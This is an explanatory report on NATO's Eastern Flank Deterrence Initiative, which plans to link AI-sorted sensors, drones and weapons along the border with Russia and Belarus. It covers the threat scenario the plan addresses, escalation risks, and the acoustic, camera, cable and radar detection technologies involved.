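# NATO's plan to use AI and drones to watch and defend its eastern border

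## What was reported in August 2026 and what the plan is

The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) is a concept for defending NATO's eastern border against Russia and Belarus. Planners at US Army Europe and Africa, the US Army headquarters in Wiesbaden, Germany, developed it with Allied Land Command (LANDCOM), NATO's headquarters for land forces. They want the countries along the border to connect their sensors, drones and long-range weapons through a shared network and use AI to sort what the sensors pick up. They also want machines to meet an attacking army before soldiers do.

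EFDI drew wide press coverage in mid-August 2026, when Politico ran a story that media from Greece to Armenia picked up. A Greek summary of 14 August, Skai.gr's *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει «ψηφιακή ασπίδα» απέναντι στη Ρωσία με drones και AI* (2026), described a plan to link thousands of drones, sensors and satellites with AI, from northern Finland to the Black Sea, so that NATO could notice an incursion early and organise a first line of defence. Six days later, TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* gave the length of this stretch as 3,500 kilometres. In both accounts, software would do much of the flying and watching, but people would have the final say over what a drone strikes. According to Skai.gr, tanks, fighter jets and artillery would remain the core of NATO's deterrence.

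The figures in these stories are less precise than they look. NATO's members on the Black Sea (Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey) have no land border with either Russia or Belarus, so a system that reaches the Black Sea covers more than the border it is supposed to watch. Some versions also mention a million drones. That figure comes from a remark by Major Ben Schiff, the US Army officer who manages the development of EFDI's data network. Explaining why software should fly the drones, he said that "we don't have a million pilots". TechRadar used the subheading "Millions of drones", and Armenpress' *NATO seeks to strengthen eastern border with drones and artificial intelligence* (2026) turned the remark into a shortage of personnel to operate one million drones, which reads like the size of a planned fleet, although his remark included no such target.

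### From kill chain to kill web

TechRadar described EFDI as a move from a "kill chain" to a "kill web". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Suppose a small drone flying along the border at night spots a column of vehicles on a forest road. Someone has to identify the vehicles, work out whose they are and track them as they move. An officer then picks a weapon that can reach them, such as an artillery battery twenty kilometres back, and a commander approves the strike. The battery fires, and the drone checks whether the shells hit. The drone in this example is a sensor, a device that gathers information, like a radar, a microphone or a satellite. The battery is an effector, meaning anything that acts on a target, such as a gun, a missile, a jammer or an attack drone.

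If jamming cuts the radio link to the battery, or the battery has run out of shells, the column drives on. There may be a rocket launcher within easy range of the road, a few kilometres away across a national border, but it can't be used to stop the column if nobody has connected it to the drone.

In a kill web, any linked sensor can pass a target to any linked effector, so the loss of one link does not break the sequence. The drone's pictures would go into a shared network, and an officer who could not use the battery would turn to the rocket launcher or to an attack drone already in the air. In *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the development of EFDI at Wiesbaden, described the international version, in which one country detects a threat and passes the information to a second country, which engages the target. The information would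 travel over a data backbone, the network and rules by which countries would share sensor data while keeping their own data stores.

A kill web changes only which sensors and weapons can connect to each other, but it doesn't determine who may order a strike. Both a kill web and an older kill chain could require a person to approve every shot or let software fire on its own. TechRadar's article somewhat confuses how the systems connect with who controls them, so readers could think that the web keeps a human in charge.

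The cross-border version was still an ambition in the spring of 2026. On 12 May Brigadier Chris Gent, a deputy chief of staff for transformation and integration, told the defence publisher Janes that he expected a first test between at least two member states by the end of the year (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*). At Crystal Arrow 2026, an exercise in Latvia, troops had connected sensors and effectors only at the national level.

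### Twenty months of work before the headlines

Work on the plan reported in August 2026 began in December 2024, when General Christopher Donahue of the US Army took command. According to Rosenberg, Donahue judged that NATO had largely lost "ground deterrence" in Europe, meaning the ability to discourage Russia from attacking by land, and that both the American headquarters and LANDCOM would have to work on restoring it. In April 2025 US European Command, which directs American forces across the continent, led a tabletop war game. Participants from all the services simulated a Russian invasion and looked for ways to stop it with the kinds of technology then appearing in Ukraine.

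The first part of the concept was a plan to defeat Russian anti-access/area-denial complexes, which are groups of long-range missiles and air defences that could keep NATO reinforcements from reaching the east. The planners wanted to find these with constant surveillance and overwhelm them with large numbers of weapons cheap enough to lose. Around May 2025 Donahue asked for a second part, a defence in depth with uncrewed systems, to make up for the small number of troops stationed near the border. This led to the uncrewed zone, a strip in front of NATO troops where machines would do the fighting. Most of the press coverage is about this later part of the concept.

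Donahue spent the summer of 2025 presenting the combined idea to the allies. It became public in July as the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line (EFDL). Khomenko, a writer for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, still used that name when describing a largely unmanned zone with layers of autonomous weapons and surveillance sensors. In January 2026 General Thomas Lowin, NATO's deputy chief of staff for operations, also discussed the idea with the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, describing an AI-assisted "automated zone" that an attacker would have to get through before reaching a "hot zone" of traditional combat. AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026) reported his comments in English nearly seven months before the Politico story.

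By May 2026, officers speaking to the defence press in Latvia were calling the "line" an "initiative". The newer name probably fits better, since "line" suggests a wall or a row of positions, and the people who devised the concept insist it is neither.

In July 2026 the German tabloid BILD obtained leaked internal documents on EFDI and shared them with other outlets of its publisher, Axel Springer, which also owns Business Insider and Politico. According to The Next Web's *NATO is building an AI ‘Kill Web’ to stop a Russian attack*, the documents explicitly name Russia as the adversary and repeatedly use the phrase "kill web". Neither point was very secret. Rosenberg's interview with Manea, published on 17 July, discussed Russia as the enemy at length, with dates and a step-by-step account of how the uncrewed zone should work. The idea had been public for about a year, and the August coverage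 seems to have added mainly Schiff's explanation of how software and people would divide the work.

### What kind of thing EFDI is

This report calls EFDI a "plan" for convenience. An undated, unsigned text posted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, calls it a "warfighting concept". The text, which reads like a US Army handout, says that EFDI "is not a plan, nor does it exist as a single unit", and that it is not a geographic line or a set of fixed positions.

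A military plan assigns particular forces to particular tasks and places, while a warfighting concept describes a way of fighting that armies use to decide what to buy and how to train. NATO already has regional plans for its eastern members, which allied leaders approved in 2023. Rosenberg told Manea that these plans remain "the law of the land" and that EFDI supplements them. If Russia attacked, commanders would still carry out the regional plans, and EFDI is supposed to give them better means of doing so.

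Those means come to 50 capabilities that the allies would have to develop and field. The text that the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance posted puts five at the top:

- a command network that uses AI and can survive attack, together with the supply and protection it needs
- a permanent network of sensors to detect and track enemy formations
- uncrewed systems that can fire on the enemy, whether or not the target is in direct view
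- "launched effects", which are generally small drones or munitions that troops send out ahead of them from a vehicle or aircraft, here for use against massed armour
- cheap guided munitions built with commercial technology

Elsewhere the text describes EFDI more broadly, including munitions and supplies placed near the border in advance, a programme of exercises, and the Forward Land Forces, the multinational units that NATO already keeps in its eastern member states. It describes Poland's East Shield and the Baltic Defence Line of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as complements to EFDI. Both are national programmes that combine traditional fortifications with sensors.

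Such a broad definition makes progress hard to judge. Rosenberg argued that EFDI was "no longer merely a concept", citing Polish bunkers and Baltic sensors among the evidence. Yet Poland had already finished a section of East Shield by November 2024, before Donahue took command. Such work helps defend the border, but it would have gone ahead without EFDI, and it gives little indication of whether the newer and harder part, the network that connects everything, is being built.

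The claim that EFDI is not a geographic line also needs qualifying, because part of it does follow lines on the map. The same text includes "a significant uncrewed zone" along NATO's no-penetration lines, which commanders do not intend to let an attacker cross. Newspapers that wrote of a robotic strip along the border were describing a real part of EFDI, but not all of it.

They also tended to describe it as purely defensive, which the drafters dispute. In the posted text, EFDI is also a proving ground where NATO forces learn to attack through similar Russian defences. The reasoning is that NATO troops who advance must be able to overcome whatever EFDI would do to a Russian attacker. Rosenberg made a related point to Manea about people who see only a defensive concept, saying "The true deterrent value lies in the ability to maneuver". Manoeuvring here means moving forces to gain an advantage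 and take ground. Replaceable drones and sensors would do much of the early fighting, and NATO would save its soldiers for the advance, which uncrewed ground vehicles cannot yet manage well.

Officers nearer the border describe a more limited role for EFDI. Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, called it one part of a multilayered approach in an interview that C4ISRNET (2026) published in May. He said it would give an attacker a "day zero problem", because NATO could detect and strike the attacking force immediately. The next layer is Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania's ability to hit targets deep behind the front.

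### Whose concept it is

It is unclear whether EFDI belongs to the US Army or to NATO. Manea introduces it as both the concept of the American command in Wiesbaden and a new NATO concept. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes that NATO "employs" EFDI, then a few paragraphs later describes it as the US Army's answer to modern warfare. Both labels have some basis, since LANDCOM, a NATO headquarters, took part in the work from early on.

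A NATO headquarters can develop a concept without the agreement of all 32 member governments. Neither Rosenberg nor the posted text mentions a decision by the North Atlantic Council, where those governments decide together. The governments have clearly adopted the regional plans and, since July 2026, a set of promises about drones. NATO (2026) declared that month that drones had become decisive on the battlefield and that the allies were rapidly expanding their ability to produce, operate and neutralise them. In an announcement the same day, NATO (2026) reported that allies were investing more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years and would train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. EFDI could make good use of all this, but its purpose is to connect one country's radars to a neighbour's rocket launchers, and a government can buy drones and train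 operators without making that connection.

That decision falls mostly to Europeans. Rosenberg told Manea that the units responsible for the uncrewed zone would largely be Finnish, Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, German and Dutch, and that the United States would not have the main role there. Rosenberg presents this as a strength because most allies have promised to spend more on defence and EFDI gives them something to spend the money on. It also means that an American headquarters has drafted much of the plan for a defence that other countries would have to pay for, staff and permit.

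The first step is much smaller than the August headlines suggested. Adamowski (2026) reported on 4 December, in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, that EFDI is to reach an initial capability against drones in 2027. Latvia is one of eight countries in the first group, according to *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* (Teige, 2026). In July the planners were working mainly on the data backbone, which they were building in Poland and the Baltic states. Those countries span only a fraction of the distance from Finland to the Black Sea.

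## The Russian attack the plan is meant to prevent

EFDI's planners are preparing for a fast land grab followed by a nuclear threat. Rosenberg told Manea that Russia would rather fight NATO this way than repeat the long war of attrition in Ukraine, which he considers its fallback. He cited Georgia in 2008, Crimea in 2014 and the first phase of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In each case, he said, Russian forces moved quickly, secured what they had taken and dared the other side to reverse it. Strategists call this a fait accompli. The 2022 example is weaker because the Russian columns that drove on Kyiv had to withdraw within weeks.

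### From an exercise to an occupied strip

In NATO's case, the scenario begins with Russia gathering troops near the border under cover of an exercise. They cross before the allies can agree on a response and occupy a piece of the eastern flank. Moscow then threatens to use nuclear weapons if anyone tries to retake it, hoping that the allies will accept the occupation. Rosenberg singled out the Suwałki Gap, the stretch of Polish and Lithuanian territory between Belarus and Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian exclave on the Baltic Sea. The only land route from the rest of NATO to the Baltic states runs through it, so occupying even a small area there could cut off three allies.

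Rosenberg thinks this could succeed partly because NATO would need much longer than Russia to assemble a force comparable to the roughly 150,000 to 190,000 soldiers Russia massed around Ukraine in 2022. The text that the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance posted gives a lower figure, 120,000 to 150,000, and says Russia deployed them "within weeks". That speed is debatable, because the build-up went on for months and American officials warned about it publicly. An army that size is hard to miss, so NATO's bigger problem would be having enough forces in place by the time it attacked.

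The allies keep few troops near the border, and Rosenberg warned that some of the units planners had counted on may not be there in future. He didn't name them, but the Associated Press story *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Trump administration intends to cut the American presence in Europe, usually around 80,000 troops. Reinforcements would have to come from farther west, within reach of what Rosenberg described as Russia's three main complexes of missiles and air defences on the eastern flank. The air defences could keep NATO aircraft away while the missiles hit the ports, railways and bases that arriving brigades need. If Russia could delay those brigades until its own troops had dug in, it wouldn't have to destroy them.

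He expects Russia to be capable of all this within about two years of a ceasefire in Ukraine. The war was still going on in December 2026, so the two years had not begun.

Murray, the deputy commander of the Estonian Division, described a smaller attack to C4ISRNET. He said the most demanding case for the alliance would be "a gambling Putin" who sends in some forces, betting that NATO won't react, and ends up "nibbling a bit of any of our countries". Russia could try that with far fewer than 150,000 soldiers and without waiting two years to rebuild its army. Faster targeting would help less here, because the gamble's success depends on whether governments decide to fight over a few villages.

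### Why the planners want to stop an attack at the border

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with consequences afterwards. Rosenberg said that NATO relied heavily on punishment before 2022. It kept small forces in the east as a tripwire, and an attack on them was supposed to bring in the rest of the alliance. The planners concluded from Ukraine's experience that retaking lost ground involves too many losses, so they want to prevent Russia from seizing any.

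Russia's nuclear threat in the scenario strengthens this argument for denial. Under a strategy of punishment, NATO acts after Russia has seized territory and made its threat, when each ally has to decide whether a strip of another country is worth the risk. If the attack stalls at the border, Russia has no conquest to protect with a nuclear threat. Denial is also more credible than punishment, provided that the weapons are visibly in place before the crisis.

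EFDI still relies partly on the threat of punishment. Murray spoke of "deterrence by punishment and denial", and Rosenberg wanted NATO to be able to "hold at risk something that Russia values", which goes beyond defending a line. The uncrewed zone, whose layers are meant to detect, disrupt and destroy an attacking force, is the part of the plan closest to pure denial.

Rosenberg drew on five lessons from Ukraine and put constant surveillance first. Drones and sensors are now so common that troops who move risk being seen and killed, which makes it very difficult to gather a large force and advance with it. This seems at odds with the scenario of a quick Russian seizure, which would require such an advance. The likely explanation is that troops in Ukraine became this exposed only after both armies had filled the battlefield with drones. NATO's border doesn't have that density of drones yet,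 so an attacker who moved soon enough might still get through.

Another concern is the use of cheap weapons in large numbers. The text posted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes weapons costing a few hundred dollars that destroy equipment worth millions, and interceptors that cost more than the drones they bring down. Rosenberg still wants expensive weapons such as Patriot interceptors, but alongside drones and munitions cheap enough to lose. He also described a large war as a contest between industries, and named industrial capacity as the main obstacle to EFDI. He said the allies know what to build but can't yet produce it at the necessary scale and price or replace it fast enough.

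His fourth lesson is about data and adaptation. Armies in Ukraine have sharply shortened the time between finding a target and firing at it, and he wants NATO to deliver new software and hardware within weeks, instead of the years its purchasing cycles used to take.

The last lesson is that Russia may keep fighting despite heavy losses. Rosenberg estimated that it was losing more than 1,000 soldiers a day, and warned against assuming that it would give up after losing a certain share of its force. If he is right, the prospect of heavy casualties in the uncrewed zone may not deter the Kremlin, and NATO would have to convince it that the survivors could not take and hold the ground.

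### Drones and missiles over allied territory

The best-known drone incursion came after Donahue had publicly presented the plan. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, more than 30 unarmed drones flew into Poland over about seven hours. Dutch F-35s and Polish F-16s took off, with an Italian radar plane in support, and allied aircraft shot down at most four of the drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Bulks Up Air Defenses with 'Eastern Sentry'* called this the alliance's first air-to-air engagement against Russia in collective self-defence. Major Polish airports closed, and a stray missile from one of the F-16s wrecked the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola. Polish officials called the incursion intentional, while Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said the alliance was still assessing it.

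Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which covers threats to a member's security. On 12 September NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence from the far north to the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The first contributions included three French Rafales, two Danish F-16s, four German Eurofighters and an air defence warship, but no additional American forces. By mid-2026 the operation also brought together mobile radars, ground-based air defences and command networks, according to Chomsky's *NATO's Eastern Sentry strengthens air defence posture on Eastern Flank*. A NATO officer described the change as a move from "an air policing mindset to an air defence mindset".

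Eastern Sentry and EFDI are both meant to link sensors and effectors along the same border, but Eastern Sentry is an air operation already under way that uses what the allies have now. The incursions seem to have affected the order of EFDI's work, since its first goal is to be able to counter drones.

Drone incidents on the eastern flank continued in 2026, and NATO noted in July that they had become more frequent. Many of the drones were Ukrainian. In late March, drones flew into Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from Russian territory, and Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) reported that they had veered off course during Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil facilities on the Baltic. On the night of 10–11 November, during another round of Ukrainian strikes, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace. Alerts told people to seek shelter, including in Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 (Sytas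 and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed both times (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026).

On 30 July, a Russian Kh-101 long-range cruise missile flew about 100 kilometres into Poland and blew a ten-metre-wide crater in a field, according to YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026). More weapons came down in the country on 20 November, injuring no one. The Polish defence minister first reported two missiles and a jet-powered drone, according to Reuters' *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations* (2026), but by 1 December the Associated Press was reporting three missiles. At least one fell about 35 kilometres from a training ground where European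 troops were preparing for a possible mission in Ukraine.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged the November incursion deliberate. It believed Russia wanted to discourage support for Ukraine and find out how much NATO would tolerate, according to NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks* (2026). Poland did not ask for Article 4 consultations this time. A few days later, the Polish military authorised shooting down a Russian drone but held fire when it turned east (Vivdych, *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*, 2026). On 27 November, a drone briefly entered Latvia from the east. The military could not establish where it came from, even after sending up an interceptor drone (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026).

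These incidents are good evidence that NATO has trouble identifying and stopping small aircraft, but much weaker evidence that Russia plans a land invasion. Russia could be testing the alliance's reactions before seizing territory, but the institute's explanation could be true even if Russia has no such plan. The stray Ukrainian drones are not evidence of Russian intentions.

### How likely a land attack is

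Russia denies that it is planning to attack NATO. In August 2026 Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, dismissed such reports as scare stories that had nothing to do with reality, and said that the aggression was coming from Europe (Mironov, 2026, *Песков заявил, что страшилки Запада о планах РФ против НАТО нереальны*). State media responded similarly to EFDI. Karpenko (2026), in *НАТО планирует укрепить границу дронами с искусственным интеллектом*, summarized the Politico story with little slant and added that Putin had called the idea of attacking NATO nonsense and a provocation. RT en Español's *El plan que teje la OTAN sobre drones en plena histeria antirrusa* (2026) attributed the plan to anti-Russian hysteria. Russian officials also denied in early 2022 that they would invade Ukraine, so their denials now carry little weight, but that doesn't show that Russia is planning an attack.

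European intelligence agencies have warned that Russia could threaten NATO territory within a few years of the fighting in Ukraine ending, C4ISRNET reported, a timeline broadly in line with Rosenberg's two years. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, gave a more immediate warning in September 2026, telling parliament that Polish intelligence saw Russian plans for drone and missile strikes on countries supporting Ukraine, which Moscow would pass off as accidents. YAC News reported that he thought the strikes were meant to paralyse NATO or show that its mutual defence clause existed only in theory. *Russian Threats to NATO's Eastern Flank* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, also describes Russia using a mix of pressure short of war and open military threats to try to gain a veto over its neighbours' alliances. Russia could carry out the strikes Tusk described, or apply this kind of pressure,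 without being ready to invade.

The two-year estimate may overstate the danger. Rutte said on 1 December that Russia was "desperate", that its economy was collapsing and that more than 50,000 of its soldiers were being killed or wounded each month. Even Rosenberg's lower figure comes to about 30,000 a month. After such losses, Russia would need to rebuild very quickly to fight NATO two years after a ceasefire. Its large joint exercise with Belarus in September 2025 officially involved about 13,000 troops, compared with some 200,000 claimed for the one in 2021. Official numbers for these exercises are unreliable, but such a drop would fit an army that is busy in Ukraine.

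Some sceptics also question how the frontline states interpret Russia's aims. Eight of their leaders declared that Russia still wanted a buffer zone from the Arctic to the Mediterranean. A commentary in Asia Times disagreed with them and described their response as continued militarisation.

Rosenberg's estimate is much more useful as a planning assumption about what Russia could do than as evidence that war is coming. He gave no probability of an attack and didn't explain how he arrived at two years. Planners have some reason to be pessimistic, since the allies would need years to build the network and the weapons, and starting after clear signs of an attack would be too late.

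### Whether the plan could itself set off a clash

Moscow's angriest response to the concept was about Kaliningrad. When Donahue unveiled the concept in July 2025, he said NATO could "take down" the exclave from the ground "in a timeframe that is unheard of". Leonid Slutsky, chair of the Russian parliament's international affairs committee, answered that an attack on Kaliningrad would be an attack on Russia and invoked Russia's nuclear doctrine (WZDM, an American radio station). Daily Tribune's *Kremlin slams NATO plan as 'trigger for WWIII'* (2025) reported the same threat of nuclear escalation. Nikolai Patrushev, an aide to Putin, later accused NATO of rehearsing the seizure of Kaliningrad and strikes on bases that house nuclear forces, and promised an "immediate and crushing" response (Kyiv Post, *Moscow Says NATO Rehearsing Kaliningrad Blockade*).

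Threats like these are partly propaganda, but a serious worry underlies them. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one country's defensive preparations look to its neighbour like preparations for an attack. Russia could see EFDI this way because its first component was a plan for defeating Russian missile and air defence complexes. If Russian commanders believed they would lose those weapons in the opening hours of a war, they might want to use them early. Some of the missiles Russia keeps in Kaliningrad can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, which makes a strike on them harder to interpret.

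Speed adds to the danger. The text posted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says that the time from detection to strike on the eastern flank has shrunk to as little as three to five minutes, and The Next Web summed up EFDI's approach as "See first, decide first, strike first". The Baltic incidents show that an officer might know little about a drone in that time. A drone arriving from Russia may be a lost Ukrainian one, and Latvia couldn't determine the origin of the one it chased in November. Firing at a stray drone's supposed launch site in Russia would be dangerous, even though shooting down the drone itself over Latvia would probably be harmless. Few commentators have worked through this problem for EFDI. OECD's *NATO Plans AI-Assisted Drone Network to Bolster Eastern Flank Defense* (2026), a machine-generated database entry, mentions escalation as a concern but doesn't describe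 how it would happen.

NATO officers reply that a person would still choose the targets, and that a strong border makes war less likely. Murray described the aim as "Prove to Russia that they shouldn't invade". Others argue that restraint is also dangerous. The Institute for the Study of War warned that if NATO lets deliberate violations pass, it will raise the threshold for responding to the next one. In ABC News' *US and NATO need to 'push' Putin* (2026), Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, accused Putin of "playing with the fear of escalation". Estonia had just closed its road crossings with Russia over an arson attack it blamed on Russian military intelligence, and Moscow had said the closure was close to triggering open war. Because Moscow says this even about closed border crossings, its warnings are a poor guide to which parts of EFDI are dangerous.

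This reply works well for sensors and drones that stay on allied soil, where they threaten only an army that crosses the border, but less well for anything on the Russian side. Murray told C4ISRNET that the kill zone, his term for the uncrewed zone, would not be symmetrical. Estonians want "no Russian boots on our territory", he said, so the zone "could be conceivably on their side of the border". He had just been talking about striking back at military targets once deterrence had failed. In that case the idea is fairly conventional, because a defender who has been attacked doesn't have to wait for the enemy to arrive.

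The text posted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance goes further on timing, saying that the uncrewed zone can be "expanded to the east ahead of crisis as authorities change", meaning as commanders receive wider permissions. It doesn't say whether the expansion would stop at the border. It might, since the zone follows defensive lines that could lie well inside NATO territory. If the expansion meant sending armed drones into Russia before Russia attacked, NATO would be starting the clash that EFDI is supposed to prevent.

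## How the border would be watched

Detection is the first of the uncrewed zone's three layers, because the zone is useless if nobody notices an attack in time. *Engineering and Constructing NATO's Technology-Forward Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (Sawser, 2026) lists the equipment that US Army engineers in Wiesbaden have in mind for this layer. The list includes unattended ground sensors, small devices that troops leave in place to pick up sound, vibration, visible light, heat and radio signals. It also includes scouting robots, drones on cables, long-range drones and the sensors of short-range air defences.

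In Sawser's slides, the sensors in the detection layer would raise the alarm, work out where the enemy's main effort is heading, track each target until something hits it, and start assessing the damage. Tracking is probably the hardest part, because a column that drives into a forest can disappear from one sensor before another finds it.

One of the drawings shows a block of ground ten kilometres wide and twenty deep, with acoustic sensors, radars and small computing stations among the mines and ditches. Lining a 3,500-kilometre border would take 350 such blocks. The drawing also includes a strip for an international monitoring agency, which would suit a ceasefire line better than NATO's border, so the drawing is better read as a template than as a map of what anyone will build.

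### Microphones

Microphones are the cheapest sensors in the plan, and they are very well suited to detecting a common threat, the Shahed, because its propeller engine is noisy. Russia builds this Iranian attack drone as the Geran. Ukraine listens for it with its Sky Fortress network, which had almost 10,000 microphones by July 2024, according to Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress* later put the number at 14,000, each costing $400 to $1,000.

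*A closer look at Lithuania’s Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (Kaszeta, 2026) describes a microphone inside a small dish that concentrates sound, a technique that armies used before radar. The units sit on radio towers and telephone poles, and software trained on engine recordings picks out the sound of drones and cruise missiles from background noise.

Zvook, a smaller Ukrainian network, can detect a drone up to 5 kilometres away and a cruise missile up to 7, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*, which relies on reporting by the Economist. An alert reaches the Ukrainian command system in under 12 seconds, with a nine-second recording so a person can check the alert.

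Sound takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 kilometres, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers more than 700 metres in that time. A single microphone also gives only a rough direction, so the software has to compare readings from several to estimate a position. Zvook's developers were working on a unit with four microphones that would measure direction to within about 5 degrees. At 5 kilometres, that is an error of more than 400 metres, which is accurate enough to send a gun crew to the right village but not to aim the gun.

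The published results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Zvook's operator gave a false alarm rate of 1.6% but didn't make clear whether this is a share of alarms or of all the sounds the software analyses. The second would mean far more false alarms, because the microphones pick up sounds all day. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine used acoustic data alone to track 20% of the targets entering its airspace. This is probably the best evidence for the technology, since it suggests other sensors were missing one target in five. The outlet also reports that the system helped Ukrainian forces bring down 80 of 84 drones in one attack. This is an interception rate, so it doesn't show how many drones the microphones detected, and radar may have found many of the same ones.

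*Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NSATU, NATO's training and assistance mission for Ukraine, adds that microphones can locate artillery up to 25 kilometres away, but that decoys and cyberattacks could mislead them. The paper offers little independent confirmation, because its author drew on press articles and used AI to help write it.

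Quiet drones are harder to identify by sound. According to the Latvian National Armed Forces' *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026), small or quiet aircraft can sound like vehicle engines, and analysts often need time to tell the difference. Wind and traffic make this more difficult.

Latvia's defence minister announced that the country was the first NATO member to have microphones to detect drones along its whole eastern border, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Latvia Strengthens the "Drone Wall" on the Eastern Border* (2025). C4ISRNET's *Latvia sends mobile intercept units to Russian border* (2026) reported in May that Major Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian army's centre for autonomous systems, called the network "quite effective" when combined with radar and cameras. Only days earlier, a drone had entered Latvia undetected and crashed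 into a lake, according to Statement's *Latvia to deploy anti-drone teams at Russian border*.

### Cameras and vibration sensors

Ordinary cameras need daylight or lamps. Thermal cameras measure the heat that people and engines give off, so they also work at night. Both need a clear view. In good weather, a camera with a strong lens can pick out a vehicle several kilometres away across open fields, but fog, heavy snow or trees can reduce that range to tens of metres.

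Poland's electronic barrier on its border with Belarus gives an idea of how many cameras close surveillance takes. The Polish Ministry of the Interior and Administration's *Completion of work on the first section of the electronic barrier* (2022) set out a plan to cover 206 kilometres with about 3,000 cameras on 2,100 poles, or about one pole every hundred metres. The whole barrier was to cost about 343 million zlotys, including cables and a monitoring centre.

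River borders needed more cameras. Poland later installed over 1,300 along 47 kilometres of two small rivers, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland upgrades electronic surveillance along Belarus border* (2025). Pozirk's *Poland moves to install electronic barrier on border river* describes a plan for about 4,500 cameras along 172 kilometres of the Bug, a larger river farther south. Online.UA's *Poland is building an "electronic barrier" on the border with Belarus* puts the cost of that plan at 279 million zlotys.

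A 3,500-kilometre border would need about 51,000 cameras if they were placed as densely as on Poland's first barrier. EFDI could manage with far fewer, because Poland built that barrier to catch people on foot, and tanks are much easier to spot.

The same barrier has about 400 kilometres of detection cable, some on the fence and some underground. Such cables generally send light down a glass fibre. Footsteps or a hand on the fence disturb the fibre and change the light that comes back, and the time it takes to return shows where the disturbance happened. Animals and wind can also set off such cables, and since an upgrade in 2025 Poland has used AI to help classify the alerts.

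Separate vibration sensors can do a similar job away from a fence. They can typically detect a walking person from tens of metres away and a tank from a few hundred, depending on the soil. They are of little use against drones.

Poland's border guards report that 98% of attempted crossings fail, but this is weak evidence of how well the sensors work. The figure leaves out crossings that nobody noticed, and the 5.5-metre steel fence and the patrols may have stopped many of the attempts that failed.

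### Radar and radio receivers

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. It gives distance as well as direction, and it works at night and in most weather. Its first problem with low-flying drones is that the curve of the Earth hides them at a distance. A common approximation for the maximum distance at which a radar can detect a target, in kilometres, is 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. For an antenna on a 10-metre mast and a drone at 50 metres, this is about 42 kilometres. Defence24's *Poland to Detect Missiles Hundreds of Miles Away* likewise gives 50 kilometres or less as the practical limit for ground radars against low-flying targets.

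Real radars do much worse against small drones. Kairišs told C4ISRNET that detecting drones at 50 to 100 metres takes a tactical radar every 10 to 20 kilometres. Hills and trees block the view, and the cheap composite materials in many drones reflect little. The echo also weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a drone that reflects a ten-thousandth as much as a fighter jet is visible at only a tenth of the range. At Kairišs's spacing, Latvia would need 20 to 40 radars for its nearly 400 kilometres of border with Russia and Belarus, and the full 3,500 kilometres would need 175 to 350.

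Poland plans to raise radars on balloons so that they can see farther before the horizon blocks their view. It has ordered four tethered balloons from the United States for $960 million. Army Recognition's *Poland fields $960M Barbara aerostat radar to detect cruise missiles* puts the height of such a radar at roughly 4 kilometres. From there, the formula gives a range of about 290 kilometres for the same drone at 50 metres, close to the 300 kilometres that Defence24 reports. The radar may not be able to detect something so small at that distance. Defence Industry Europe's *Poland signs USD 970 million deal for early warning aerostats* expected the first balloon by the end of 2026 and the full system a year later. A large balloon on a cable is also an easy target, so it would be most useful before a war starts.

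Ground radars are vulnerable because an enemy can trace their signals. Russia quickly destroyed much of Ukraine's radar in 2022, which is one reason Ukrainian engineers turned to microphones. Lithuania has installed passive radars, which transmit nothing and typically use echoes of signals from other transmitters, such as broadcast towers.

Lithuania's defence ministry admitted in October 2026 that its surveillance was not good enough against small, low-flying objects. Some had disappeared from the screens after entering the country, and more short-range and passive equipment was still a few years away, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania flags drone detection gaps as new radars remain years away* (2026). Supply is part of the problem. Euronews' *The Baltics need more drone radars, but European bottlenecks loom* (2026) reported equipment shortages across Europe.

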